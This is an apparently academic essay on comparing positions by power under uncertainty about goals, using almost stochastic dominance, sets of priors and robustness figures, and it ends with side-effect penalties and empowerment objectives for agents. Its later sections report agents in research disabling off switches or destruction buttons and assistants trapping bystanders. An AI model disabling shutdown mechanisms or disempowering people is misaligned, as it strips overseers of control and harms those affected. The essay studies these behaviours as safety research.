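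The two areas differ by 0.05, which is also veto's lead in average attainable value. In general, the difference between the areas equals the difference between the averages, so the violation share is below 1/2 exactly when the first position has the higher average.

A third of goals favour boost, but the violation share is only 20% because boost's advantage is never more than 0.1, while veto's is as large as 0.2. The share also depends on how m is distributed, not just on its mean. If half the prior's weight is on m = 0 and half on m = 1, the violation share rises to 33%, but a power score would not show this difference because the averages are still 0.75 and 0.70.

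Leshno and Levy prove that X almost dominates Y at tolerance ε exactly when X is at least as good as Y for every evaluator φ whose steepest slope is at most 1/ε − 1 times its shallowest slope. At a tolerance of 20%, the largest allowed ratio is 4. We can check this with an evaluator who counts improvements below 2/3 as k times as important as improvements above it. For this evaluator, choosing veto over boost gains 1/15 and loses k/60, so veto is at least as good as boost exactly when k is at most 4.

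As the tolerance approaches 1/2, the ratio approaches 1 and only straight lines are left, so the test compares averages, as a power score does. A tolerance near zero allows almost any φ, so the test is close to first-order dominance. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (Müller and Wiesel, 2026) divides the violation by the compensating area instead of the total area. Its parameter γ runs from 0 for ordinary dominance to 1 for a comparison of averages, and is 0.25 for veto over boost.

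### Leaving out extreme goals instead

We can also apply Leshno and Levy's test to the lotteries themselves, which avoids a prior over m. Consider an agent that likes A best and C least. Whatever its m, its best lottery is (1/2, 1/2, 0) with a veto and (3/5, 1/5, 1/5) with a boost. Its chance of missing its best outcome is 0.1 higher with the veto, and its chance of getting its worst outcome is 0.2 higher with the boost. If we treat the three outcomes as equally spaced, like sums of money, the violation share for veto over boost is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. The share is the same however the agent ranks the outcomes.

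In this version, φ is the agent's own goal, so the limit on slopes restricts goals instead of evaluators. The best outcome is worth 1 − m more than the middle one, and the middle one is worth m more than the worst. Neither gap may be more than 1/ε − 1 times the other, so m must lie between ε and 1 − ε. With a tolerance of 1/3, the test leaves out agents with m below 1/3 or above 2/3, and all remaining agents find veto at least as good as boost.

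| Comparison | Violation share of attainable values, m uniform | Violation share of lotteries, no prior over m |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice over veto | 0% | 0% |
| Faulty free choice over veto | under 0.005% | 0.7% |
| Veto over boost | 20% | 33% |

Almost dominance was designed for cases like the faulty free choice. A tolerance of 1% is enough for either method to rank it above a veto, and the lottery method then leaves out only goals with m below 0.01 or above 0.99.

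The lottery method compares positions under one goal at a time, so it can't offset one agent's loss with another's gain, as a comparison of distributions can. The calculation is this simple only because each agent's best lottery depends on the order of its preferences and not on m. For other positions, we would have to limit the range of goals and check directly whether the positions rank the same way under all the remaining goals.

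### How large a tolerance to allow

A tolerance just below 1/2 is too lenient, because even a tiny difference in averages would be enough to rank a pair. In *Make Almost Stochastic Dominance really Almost*, Guo, Wong and Zhu (2013) therefore recommend setting a much smaller limit in advance, such as 5%. With that limit, both methods rank the faulty free choice above a veto, and neither ranks veto above boost.

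Levy, Leshno and Leibovitch (2010), in *Economically relevant preferences for all observed epsilon*, instead used the choices of 400 experimental subjects to define the preferences that people actually show. They report that the size of the payoffs and the structure of the prospects hardly affected the results. Guo and colleagues describe the approach as finding the largest violation each subject would accept, then checking whether the actual violation is below every subject's limit.

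Tolerances estimated this way are about money, and there is good reason not to apply them to power. A subject who accepts a small chance of a worse payoff also gets the chance of a better one. When a designer chooses veto over boost for an unknown user, the losses fall on some possible users and the gains go to others. A user who wants one particular outcome doesn't benefit because easy-to-please users would have done well. People who take risks with their own money may be much less willing to accept losses for some people in exchange for gains for others.

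Leshno and Levy suggest raising the best payoff of one prospect until, say, 95% of subjects choose it, and then calculating the violation share. A similar experiment could measure the tolerance for power by showing designers how well two sets of controls would serve a range of users and raising one set's highest values in the same way. The answers would probably depend on what the controls are for, and a designer of emergency controls might allow hardly any violation.

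### Which evaluators the test ignores

In Leshno and Levy's title, "most" means everyone whose utility function isn't extreme, not a count of decision makers. They regard a utility function as extreme if its slope varies too much, and they acknowledge that this is partly subjective. Their example of someone who doesn't care about money beyond the first dollar is convincing. But the restriction also excludes logarithmic utility, one of the most common assumptions in economics, whenever payoffs can approach zero, because its slope has no upper limit there.

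Almost dominance also excludes some reasonable evaluators of power. At any tolerance above zero, it excludes a designer who wants every user to get at least 0.6, because the designer's valuation jumps at 0.6 and a jump is infinitely steep. This designer has a clear reason to choose boost over a veto, because boost never gives less than 0.6 and a veto gives less to one user in five. Almost dominance also excludes squaring if attainable values can be anywhere from 0 to 1, because the slope of the square is zero at 0. It therefore doesn't guarantee agreement with Heitzig and Potham's score. Ordinary first-order dominance does, if it compares capabilities instead of attainable values and counts the capabilities of all listed goals equally.

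### The corrected second-order test

Leshno and Levy (2002) also defined an almost second-order test, but the theorem meant to support it is false. Tzeng, Huang and Shih (2013) give a counterexample in *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*. One prospect pays 2 with probability 3/4 and 5 with probability 1/4. Another pays 1 with probability 1/4 and 3 with probability 3/4. Under Leshno and Levy's test, the first prospect almost dominates the second at a tolerance of 20%. But Tzeng and colleagues construct a utility function in the class allowed at 20% for which the second prospect's expected utility is higher by 3/16.

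The original test measured violations between the cumulative curves, but second-order preferences depend on the running area under those curves. So Tzeng and colleagues plot the running area for each prospect and measure the violation between the two new curves. They also require the dominating prospect to have at least as high a mean. By this measure, the violation share in their counterexample is 37.5%, so a test with a 20% tolerance no longer ranks the pair.

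For veto over boost with m uniform, the corrected second-order share is 24.8%, compared with 20% at first order. With a tolerance of 22%, veto therefore almost dominates boost at first order but not at second order, although ordinary first-order dominance always implies second-order dominance. Guo, Wong and Zhu (2013), in *Almost Stochastic Dominance and Moments*, find that under the corrected definition, almost first-order dominance does not in general imply almost second-order dominance. The implication can fail because the tolerance limits how much the slope of φ can vary at first order, but how much its curvature can vary at second order.

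Limiting how much the curvature varies doesn't limit the slope. For example, φ(v) = −(1 − v)² has the same curvature everywhere, so the corrected test includes it at every tolerance, yet it gives almost no weight to improvements near 1. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* proposes another second-order rule that can exclude extremely risk-averse utility functions, which the existing rules can't exclude. Anyone who reports an almost second-order ranking of positions should state which definition they used as well as the tolerance. For most purposes, the first-order version is easier to interpret.

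### Whether the rankings are consistent

Almost first-order dominance is transitive as long as every comparison uses the same tolerance, prior and scale, because it then amounts to agreement among a fixed class of evaluators. Its rankings therefore can't form the cycles that majority counts can.

Some newer versions lose this property because they square the differences. Müller and Wiesel give an example with three distributions, X, Y and Z. From X to Y, and again from Y to Z, a few values fall by 1 and a larger number rise by 1. The squared violation share is 1/11 at each step but 1/6 from X to Z. The losses affect the same part of the distribution both times, so they add up to 2, which counts as 4 when squared. The gains affect different parts, so each still counts as 1. A tolerance of 1/10 therefore allows both steps but not the combined comparison. Without squaring, the share is 1/11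 for all three comparisons.

This problem matters in machine learning, where researchers have used almost dominance to compare models by their distributions of test scores. One reason for using it is that a finite sample of scores can hardly confirm that one model is ahead at every point of the distribution. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) uses both first-order and second-order versions. The paper builds on a transport-based approach by del Barrio and colleagues, the source of the squared ratio that Müller and Wiesel criticise. They make the same criticism of a 2024 benchmarking method by Rioux and colleagues. Applying a fixed threshold to such ratios may give a leaderboard contradictory rankings.

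Müller and Wiesel's own version is transitive and can compare whole lists of quantities. They use it to compare hourly sunshine in Rome and Siegen, treating each day as a list of 24 measurements. From 2004 to 2024, the violation was between 11% and 16% of the compensating difference in Rome's favour.

The same formula could compare values goal by goal, which would solve the main problem with comparing distributions. The list for a position would contain its attainable value for each goal, weighted by the prior. The violation share would be the total loss across the goals that do worse, divided by all losses and gains combined. For the two urns above, with 0.01 of movable probability at the first, this share is 48%, although comparing the distributions gives no violation. A small tolerance would correctly leave the pair unranked. For veto and boost, the share is still 20%, because both values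 rise with m and so both methods match the same goals.

Almost dominance also tolerates small errors in a model much better than ordinary dominance does. For bounded random quantities, an arbitrarily small change to one distribution can destroy first-order dominance. Müller and Wiesel prove that the violation, measured by γ, can grow by no more than the average size of the change divided by the original difference in averages. Making free choice faulty lowers its value by 0.005 on average, and its original average lead over veto is 0.25, so γ can be at most 0.02, and it is actually about 0.00005.

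In larger problems, one would have to estimate the violation share from a sample of goals. For each of, say, 1,000 goals, one would compute the value attainable from each position, then compare the two sets of values either goal by goal or after sorting each list. Guo and colleagues describe a bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the data to judge whether the true share exceeds the limit. Their test compares two independent samples, so it would need adapting if the same goals were used for both positions.

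### Background noise

We could also keep the extreme evaluators and ask whether they would still disagree in a noisier world. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove that if X has a higher mean than Y, some independent random quantity Z makes X + Z first-order dominate Y + Z. Tarsney independently found examples of this with simple gambles. The converse is also true, so independent noise can never make the option with the lower mean dominant.

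Pomatto and colleagues describe a gamble that pays $12 or loses $10 with equal probability. Someone who can't afford to lose $10 would refuse it. But if that person's wealth is already subject to independent risks with a standard deviation of about $3,525 and a suitable distribution, taking the gamble first-order dominates refusing it, so anyone who prefers more money to less should accept. These risks average the gap between the two options' cumulative distribution curves over a wide range. The gap is negative in some places, but its total is positive because the gamble has a positive mean.

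The noise can't be bounded in cases like veto and boost, because the lowest possible total with a veto would then be 0.1 below the lowest with a boost, and veto couldn't dominate. Normally distributed noise isn't enough either, because extreme values have to be more likely than in a normal distribution. For gambles with limited payoffs, Pomatto and colleagues give a general recipe with an upper limit on the noise it needs. Applied to veto and boost with m uniform, the limit is a standard deviation of about 38, on a scale where the best outcome is worth only 1 more than the worst. Noise designed for this pair might be smaller.

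Applying this result to power would require goals that also depend on things no position can affect, such as events far away. These would add the same random quantity, or background noise, to the agent's utility from either position. But an agent that maximises expected utility would still make the same choice, because the noise changes the expected utility of both positions by the same amount. Adding background noise therefore can't increase the number of pairs that inclusion, or any other goal-by-goal test, ranks.

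Noise can produce agreement only among evaluators who already share a prior. If the prior on m is uniform, enough noise makes veto dominate boost, but if the prior's mean is below 1/3, enough noise makes boost dominate veto. Both results match the ranking by average attainable value. Someone who accepts a prior but is unsure about φ could therefore use the theorem to support using averages, but it can't help them choose the prior.

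The theorem applies to a designer whose φ covers the user's total utility, including all the background events. A designer who instead wants the controls themselves to give every user at least 0.6 has no reason to include those unrelated events, and would still prefer boost.

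## Reporting power as an interval over many priors

Even with background noise, a ranking by averages depends on a prior over goals that someone has to choose. A person who finds several priors equally defensible can calculate the power score under each and report the lowest and highest results.

This approach draws on the theory of imprecise probability, much of which comes from a 1991 book by the statistician Peter Walley. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a set of priors to a committee. Each member has a definite opinion about everything, but the committee holds only the opinions that all its members share.

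A set of priors can also show how much someone knows, which a single prior often can't. Suppose you have seen one coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and know nothing about a second coin. If you had to give a single probability of heads for each, you would probably choose 1/2 for both. With sets, you can use only 1/2 for the first coin and everything from 0 to 1 for the second. Similarly, a designer who has studied hundreds of users and one who has studied none might both use a prior under which m averages 1/2. Their power scores would be identical, but the first designer could justify a much narrower set of priors.

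### Intervals for the four positions

In the urn example, a position's score depends only on the prior's mean of m, as long as every goal runs from 0 to 1. If we allow every prior, the mean can be anything from 0 to 1. Each score rises or stays the same as the mean rises, so the lowest scores come from the prior that puts all its probability on m = 0, and the highest from the one that puts it all on m = 1.

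| Position | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 1 | 1 |
| Veto | 1/2 | 1 |
| Boost | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| No control | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Goals still need a common scale when power is measured over many priors. Without one, the priors could include goals with rewards of any size, and the scores would have no upper limit.

### Bounding the difference

The intervals for two positions can overlap even when one position has more power under every prior considered. The intervals for veto and no control overlap between 1/2 and 2/3, but under any one of these priors veto's score is higher by (1 + mean)/6, which is always between 1/6 and 1/3.

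The overlap is misleading because it compares scores from different priors. Having a veto scores 1/2 only if all agents are hard to please, and having no control scores 2/3 only if all agents are easy to please. No single prior can make both true. We should calculate the difference under each prior and then find the lowest and highest values of that difference.

Identical intervals can mislead too. If we allow every prior, guaranteed A and guaranteed B both score anywhere from 0 to 1, but the difference between their scores can be anything from −1 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a coin of unknown bias. Heads and tails both have a probability between 0 and 1, but the two intervals don't show that the probabilities must add up to 1.

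For veto and boost, the difference is (3 × mean − 1)/10. Over all priors it runs from −0.1 to 0.2, so the pair stays unranked. If we know that the mean of m is between 0.4 and 0.6, the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.08, and veto ranks higher. The separate intervals don't show this ranking because they overlap, with veto at 0.70 to 0.80 and boost at 0.68 to 0.72.

### Choosing the set

**All symmetric priors.** The only assumption here is that relabelling the outcomes does not change the prior. This set gives the same four intervals as the set of all priors, because the urn's rules are already the same for A, B and C. It does help with positions that favour a particular outcome. Under every prior in the set, guaranteed A scores the same as no control, between 1/3 and 2/3, and boost leads both by at least 2/15. Orbit totals give the same rankings.

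One way to choose the set of priors is to put bounds on a few of their features, such as the limits of 0.4 and 0.6 on the mean of m. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, choose alternative weights for development indices in a similar way, assuming that people have agreed on the smallest and largest weight each component may have. People who can't agree on a prior might still agree that hard-to-please agents should get between a fifth and a half of the weight.

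**A reference prior plus an arbitrary part.** Here we start with one prior D and allow every mixture

(1 − ε) × D + ε × Q,

where Q can be any prior at all. Statisticians call this ε-contamination. At ε = 0 only the reference prior is left, and the result is an ordinary power score. At ε = 1 every prior is allowed, so one position ranks above another only if no goal disagrees. Foster and colleagues suggest using values in between to fill the gap between these two ways of measuring freedom of choice.

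The mixture suits someone who thinks the prior is right for most agents but may be completely wrong about the rest. Someone who thinks it is slightly wrong about everyone could instead include all priors within some distance of it, as *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (2026) does for classifiers. If we measure distance by how far the values of m have to move on average to turn one prior into the other, veto stays ahead of boost for every prior less than 1/6 away from the uniform prior.

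A serious drawback of using a set that contains every prior is that later evidence about the agent may not narrow the range of probabilities. Suppose agents have either m = 0 or m = 1, and we observe behaviour that is ten times as likely if m = 1. A prior probability p that m = 1 then becomes 10p/(1 + 9p). This still ranges from 0 to 1 as p does, so we have learned nothing. If we had started with p between 0.1 and 0.9, the new range would be about 0.53 to 0.99, which is enough to rank veto above boost.

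Walley, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replied that such a trivial result is appropriate for complete ignorance, and that one can learn reasonably well from evidence by starting with a set that leaves out only the most extreme priors. This matters for Heitzig and Potham's suggestion of a power score whose prior over goals changes with evidence, because a version that started with every possible prior would never change.

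### How much of the prior can be arbitrary

We can also increase ε until the ranking fails and report the value at which it does. For veto over boost, with m uniform in the reference prior, the calculation has four steps.

1. Under the reference prior, veto leads by 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05.
2. The arbitrary part hurts veto most if it is certain of m = 0, where boost leads by 0.1.
3. The smallest possible difference is therefore (1 − ε) × 0.05 − ε × 0.1, or 0.05 − 0.15ε.
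4. This reaches zero at ε = 1/3.

So veto stays at least as high until more than a third of the prior is arbitrary. Foster and colleagues prove the general formula

r = A/(A + B),

where A is the lead under the reference weights and B is the largest lead the other side can have under any weights. If the other side never leads, r is 1.

| Ranking | A | B | Robustness r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice over veto | 0.25 | 0 | 100% |
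| Veto over no control | 0.25 | 0 | 100% |
| Faulty free choice over veto | 0.245 | 0.0033 | 98.7% |
| Veto over boost | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33.3% |

The third row is useful because inclusion leaves both of the last two pairs unranked. The robustness figure shows that the ranking is nearly certain for one pair and open to reasonable doubt for the other.

Australia's lead over Sweden on the Human Development Index holds under all weights, so its robustness to changes in the weights is 100%. The figure is 27.9% for Iceland's lead over the United States and 14.3% for Ireland's lead over Canada.

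In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) use the same idea to judge individual predictions by a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. They mix the classifier's probability distribution with an arbitrary one and increase ε until the predicted category changes. If the winning category leads by d in probability, the prediction holds until ε = d/(1 + d). This is the formula above with B = 1, since the arbitrary distribution can put all its probability on the rival category.

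In their experiments with simulated data, this figure remained a good guide to which predictions to trust when the training data were scarce or came from a different distribution, while standard measures of uncertainty did worse. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on rankings of power, where it is much harder to say what a correct ranking would be.

The figure also depends on several choices.

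- **The reference prior.** If the mean of m is 0.4 instead of 0.5, veto leads by only 0.02, and r falls to 1/6.
- **The scale.** Suppose the reference prior draws three raw utilities uniformly between 0 and 1, while the arbitrary part can use any utilities in that range. Veto's lead is then 0.025, boost can still lead by 0.1, and r is 20%.
- **What the arbitrary part may contain.** If everyone agrees that m is never below 0.2, boost can lead by at most 0.04, and r rises to 56%.

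### Computing the bounds in larger problems

If the list of goals is finite and the conditions on the weights are linear, we can find the bounds by linear programming. We first calculate how much better X is than Y for each goal, which usually takes the most computation. The difference in scores is the weighted average of these numbers. One linear program finds the lowest possible difference and another finds the highest.

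Suppose the list has three goals, with m = 0, 1/2 and 1, and veto's lead over boost is −0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, respectively. If every goal must get at least a fifth of the weight, two fifths are left to distribute freely. Veto's weighted average lead is lowest, at −0.01, when all the free weight goes to the first goal, and highest, at 0.11, when it all goes to the last. This range includes zero, so the pair is just barely unranked. Raising the minimum weight to a quarter changes the range to 0.0125 to 0.0875, which is entirely positive, so veto ranks higher.

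The same principle applies to the mixture, because the worst choice of the arbitrary part always puts all its weight on a single goal. We therefore need only the reference prior and the goal that most favours the other side to calculate r.

If any goal is allowed, we can still find that worst goal exactly. For each lottery at an extreme point of Y's option set, a linear program finds the utilities between 0 and 1 that maximize the lottery's lead over X's best option. B is the largest of these leads. For example, if we compare a boost of A with the veto's option set, the worst goal values only A, and the boost leads by 0.1.

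When a set has no simple formula for r, we can calculate the lowest difference for a given ε and search for the ε at which it reaches zero. Enlarging the set never raises the lowest difference, so we can keep halving the range that contains the answer. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) finds its robustness values by locating a root in this way.

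Large Markov decision processes often have too many extreme points for exact methods. Sampling priors at random instead understates the range, because the lowest and highest values lie at the corners of the set, where random samples rarely fall.

The error can be large. Suppose a designer lists 100 goals, with m evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and draws their weights at random, with every set of weights equally likely. The means of m cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so almost certainly none of a thousand such priors would have a mean below 1/3. The designer would report that veto beat boost under every prior tested, although a prior with all its weight on the goal with m = 0 puts boost ahead by 0.1.

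Sampling can prove that a pair is unranked by finding a disagreement, but finding none doesn't prove that the pair is ranked. Sampling single goals works better than sampling mixtures of them, and it helps to add extreme cases by hand, such as a goal that values only one outcome and a goal that rejects only one.

### Decision rules for a set of priors

Using these intervals to choose a position requires a decision rule. Troffaes (2018) compares the main rules in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*.

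- Interval dominance rejects an option if its highest score is below another option's lowest.
- Maximality rejects an option if some other option scores higher under every prior in the set.
- E-admissibility keeps only the options that score highest under at least one prior.
- Worst-case choice, also called Γ-maximin, picks the option whose lowest score is highest.

The table applies these rules to veto and boost. In the last row, the set is a uniform prior with 10% arbitrary.

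| Mean of m | Veto | Boost | Interval dominance | Maximality and E-admissibility | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.50–1.00 | 0.60–0.80 | Keeps both | Keep both | Boost |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.68–0.72 | Keeps both | Veto | Veto |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.725–0.775 | 0.69–0.71 | Veto | Veto | Veto |

Interval dominance wrongly compares scores from different priors. Around the uniform prior, it can rank veto above boost only while less than a seventh of the prior is arbitrary, compared with a third when we bound the difference between their scores. But it is faster than maximality, needing 2n optimisations for n options instead of n² − n, or 200 instead of 9,900 for 100 positions. Troffaes recommends it as a first filter because it never rejects an option that the more precise rules would keep.

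Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are two options, but can differ when there are three. Suppose we add a compromise position to the urn example, in which the agent decides which outcome gets seven tickets, which gets four and which gets two. This position is worth (7 + 4m)/13, which is more than veto is worth if m is below 1/5, and more than boost is worth if m is above 4/7, so maximality keeps all three. But the compromise is never the best of the three, so E-admissibility rejects it.

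The case for rejecting the compromise is strong, because a designer who tosses a coin between veto and boost gives the agent an average of 0.55 + 0.35m, which is better than the compromise for every goal. Maximality still permits the compromise because it compares options only in pairs. If the designer may randomise, the two rules agree again.

Worst-case choice always produces an answer, but in the urn example it is the same as assuming that every agent has m = 0, since all the scores are lowest there. The rule was meant to avoid choosing a prior, but this amounts to choosing a rather extreme one. It also ignores scores away from the worst case. For example, an option that distributes three, two and zero tickets among the outcomes, instead of boost's three, one and one, is worth 3/5 + 2m/5. This is better than boost for every m above 0, yet the rule treats the two as tied.

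In an example by Troffaes with six bets on a coin, the worst-case rule selects a bet that pays 2.35 whatever happens. E-admissibility rules that bet out because it isn't the best under any probability in the set being considered.

Decision rules that don't narrow the options to one can lead to bad outcomes when choices come in sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the philosopher Adam Elga's example of two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. A person who can't rank either bet against refusing it might refuse both, although accepting both guarantees a gain of 5.

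Similarly, an agent that freely swaps unranked positions could trade the slightly improved boost, which gives its chosen outcome a probability of 0.62, for a veto, and then trade the veto for the plain boost. It would end up worse off for every goal. An agent that looks at the whole sequence avoids this, because the first position ranks above the last.

### Whether the boundary is arbitrary

The most common objection is that the limits of a set of priors are as arbitrary as a single prior, since there is no clear reason to allow a mean of 0.4 but not 0.39. The choice of limits can affect the ranking. If they were 0.3 and 0.7, the difference between veto and boost would run from −0.01 to 0.11, and the two would be unranked again.

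Making the edge less sharp leads to a regress. We could use a set of sets of priors, or assign a probability to each prior in the set. But averaging the priors, weighted by those probabilities, gives a single prior again. Weighting all means between 0.4 and 0.6 equally, for example, gives a mean of 0.5 and the familiar scores of 0.75 and 0.70. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that we should therefore stay with a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the right level of detail is a practical matter, and that we should add only as much as the problem requires.

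Reporting power over a set of priors at least shows how sensitive the result is to the choice of prior. If a designer reports a power difference of 0.02 to 0.08 for prior means between 0.4 and 0.6, a critic can see that the result depends on the assumed mean and can challenge that assumption.

The robustness figure goes further because we can calculate it without choosing a boundary, so people who disagree about the boundary can use the same figure. Detavernier and De Bock call this an important advantage of their method, which measures how much uncertainty a prediction could withstand, regardless of how much there actually is. We still have to decide whether withstanding up to a third is enough, and the reference prior still affects the answer.

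The objection is stronger against the parts of the model that do not vary across the set of priors. For example, every interval in this section assumes the same three outcomes. Merging B and C, which reversed the ranking of veto and boost under one power score, can also hide disagreement between priors.

After the merger, an agent that wants A has m = 0, and an agent that wants the merged outcome has m = 1. Every symmetric prior over the two outcomes makes these agents equally common, so the mean of m is 1/2 and veto always leads by 0.05. The interval shrinks to a single point. A pair that was unranked under all symmetric priors now has a ranking that looks perfectly robust, but only because the model no longer distinguishes B from C. Anyone unsure how to divide the outcomes should repeat the calculation for each reasonable division and report the widest range.

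## Using a partial ranking in an agent's objective

A designer can leave veto and boost unranked, but an agent that learns from rewards still needs a number for an action that swaps one for the other. Existing objectives get this number by averaging over goals. A partial ranking could replace some of this averaging, but the designer would then have to decide how much to penalize an unranked change.

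### Penalties on changes in power

Reward functions usually leave out some things their designers care about. A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. Listing everything a robot shouldn't disturb is impractical, so researchers proposed penalising actions that change what the robot could achieve afterwards.

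Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = the highest attainable average of γ^N,

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get there. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never reach y. Their penalty, relative reachability, compares the current state s_t with a baseline state s′_t, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

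d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

The sum runs over all |S| states s and includes only decreases. The agent receives its task reward minus β × d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

In one test, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took a longer path that left the box movable. A simpler penalty, based only on how hard it was to get back to the baseline state, failed because neither path allowed an exact return, so both received the maximum penalty.

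Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the goals of reaching single states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. They call the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Let Q_i(s, a) be the attainable value under auxiliary reward i after the agent takes action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

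R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

AUP was tested in five small gridworlds with 30 randomly drawn auxiliary rewards. Each one checked for a different mistake, such as bumping into a person or disabling the agent's off switch. The full method avoided all five mistakes, relative reachability avoided three, and an ordinary learning agent avoided two. As few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough, which suggests that attainable values for different goals tend to rise and fall together.

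AUP penalises increases as well as decreases in what an agent can achieve, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. An agent can achieve more for almost any goal if it disables the switch than if it lets itself be shut down, so a penalty on decreases alone gives it no reason to leave the switch working. A version of AUP that penalised only decreases did disable the switch.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. They used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration. Compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, AUP reduced side effects by 72% on one task and by 61% on another, where it also earned 11% more reward. Results were weaker on the other two tasks, with a reduction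 of only a quarter on one and 37% on the other, where AUP earned less reward.

The penalty is still in use. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply the same sum of absolute changes to the scores that weaker overseers give a stronger agent's proposed actions. However, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly examined the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating them, not when training them.

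### Objectives that maximise people's power

Other researchers train agents to increase the power of the people they assist. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses effective empowerment, a version of the empowerment score calculated from how the person and the robot actually behave. The robot never estimates what the person wants. But the theorem connecting effective empowerment to the person's average reward assumes a uniform distribution over reward functions, which is a symmetric prior.

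Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapted the idea to coding assistants. Their method takes a program someone wrote, cuts it off at a random point, and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the continuation is. The assistant learns to supply the longest continuation whose estimated probability stays above a threshold and then stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer. In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often.

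This method doesn't list goals, but its training data still weight some intentions more than others. A continuation that is obvious to most programmers may be a decision that an unusual programmer wants to make themselves.

Heitzig and Potham add up a person's capabilities over an explicit list of goals, as described earlier. For several people, they then combine the individual scores I_h into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I_h),

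where a larger ξ (xi) gives more protection to the least powerful. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have one bit of power each, so P is 0. If one of them drops to zero bits, P becomes negative however much power the other gains. The robot favours actions that lead to more long-term power but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one, because the score probably misses some aspects of power.

### The agent's power and people's power

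Limiting an agent's power does not necessarily protect people's power. AUP and relative reachability measure what the *agent* could achieve. Suppose a robot locks someone in a room and keeps the key. The robot could unlock the door at the next step, so its own attainable values hardly change and the penalty is small, even though the person has lost nearly all their options.

Conversely, an agent can protect people's power by holding on to its own. In a toy model, Heitzig and Potham prove that their robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, because the user would permanently lose its help. It would usually leave a pause button working. They also note that a robot that does research for people might gain more power from the findings than the people do.

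The effects of an empowerment objective also depend on which people it covers. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants in 400 randomly generated gridworlds that contained a user and a bystander. When the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, the bystander had less empowerment than with a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal, and others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them didn't help the user.

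In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues trained the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The sum gives both people equal weight, and the researchers acknowledge that no weighting is obviously correct.

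A designer who wants to limit the agent's power and protect people's power therefore needs to check the ranking for two warning signs: the agent moving to a higher-ranked position, and a person moving to a lower-ranked one.

Ranking by inclusion also doesn't account for the fact that extra options can confuse people. In a model by Heitzig and Potham, the robot would offer only about 19 options if people choose moderately reliably (a rationality parameter of 3) and the exponent is 2.

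### Where the averaging happens

Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and AUP belong to one family:

d = Σ w_x × f(V_x(s′_t) − V_x(s_t)).

Here x ranges over goals, V_x is the attainable value for goal x, and w_x is its weight, so the weights act as a prior over goals. The function f determines whether gains count. They suggest that one could learn unequal weights from human feedback.

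| Objective | Whose power | Goals and weights | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Agent's | Reaching each single state, equal weights | Losses |
| AUP | Agent's | Auxiliary rewards, equal weights | Gains and losses |
| Effective empowerment | One person's | No listed goals, but a uniform prior in the theorem about reward | Level of power |
| Empowering coding assistant | One person's | Continuations found in human-written programs | Level of power |
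| Heitzig and Potham's objective | Everyone's | Listed goals, equal weights | Level of power |

The urn example illustrates the effect of f. Suppose m is uniform and a robot can replace a user's boost with a veto. The replacement raises the user's average attainable value by 0.05, because goals that favour veto contribute a gain of 0.067 and goals that favour boost contribute a loss of 0.017. An AUP-style penalty on the user's values adds these two amounts instead of subtracting the loss from the gain, so it penalises a change of 0.083.

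Dividing by boost's average of 0.70 and multiplying by 0.67, the value of λ in the gridworld tests, gives a penalty of 0.08. The objective would therefore penalize the robot for a change that benefits the user on average. Penalizing gains makes sense when the aim is to keep the *agent* from becoming more powerful, but much less sense when the gains are in the user's power.

### Five designs

Nobody seems to have published an agent objective that directly uses a partial ranking of power over all goals. The following designs are illustrative, although most resemble published ones.

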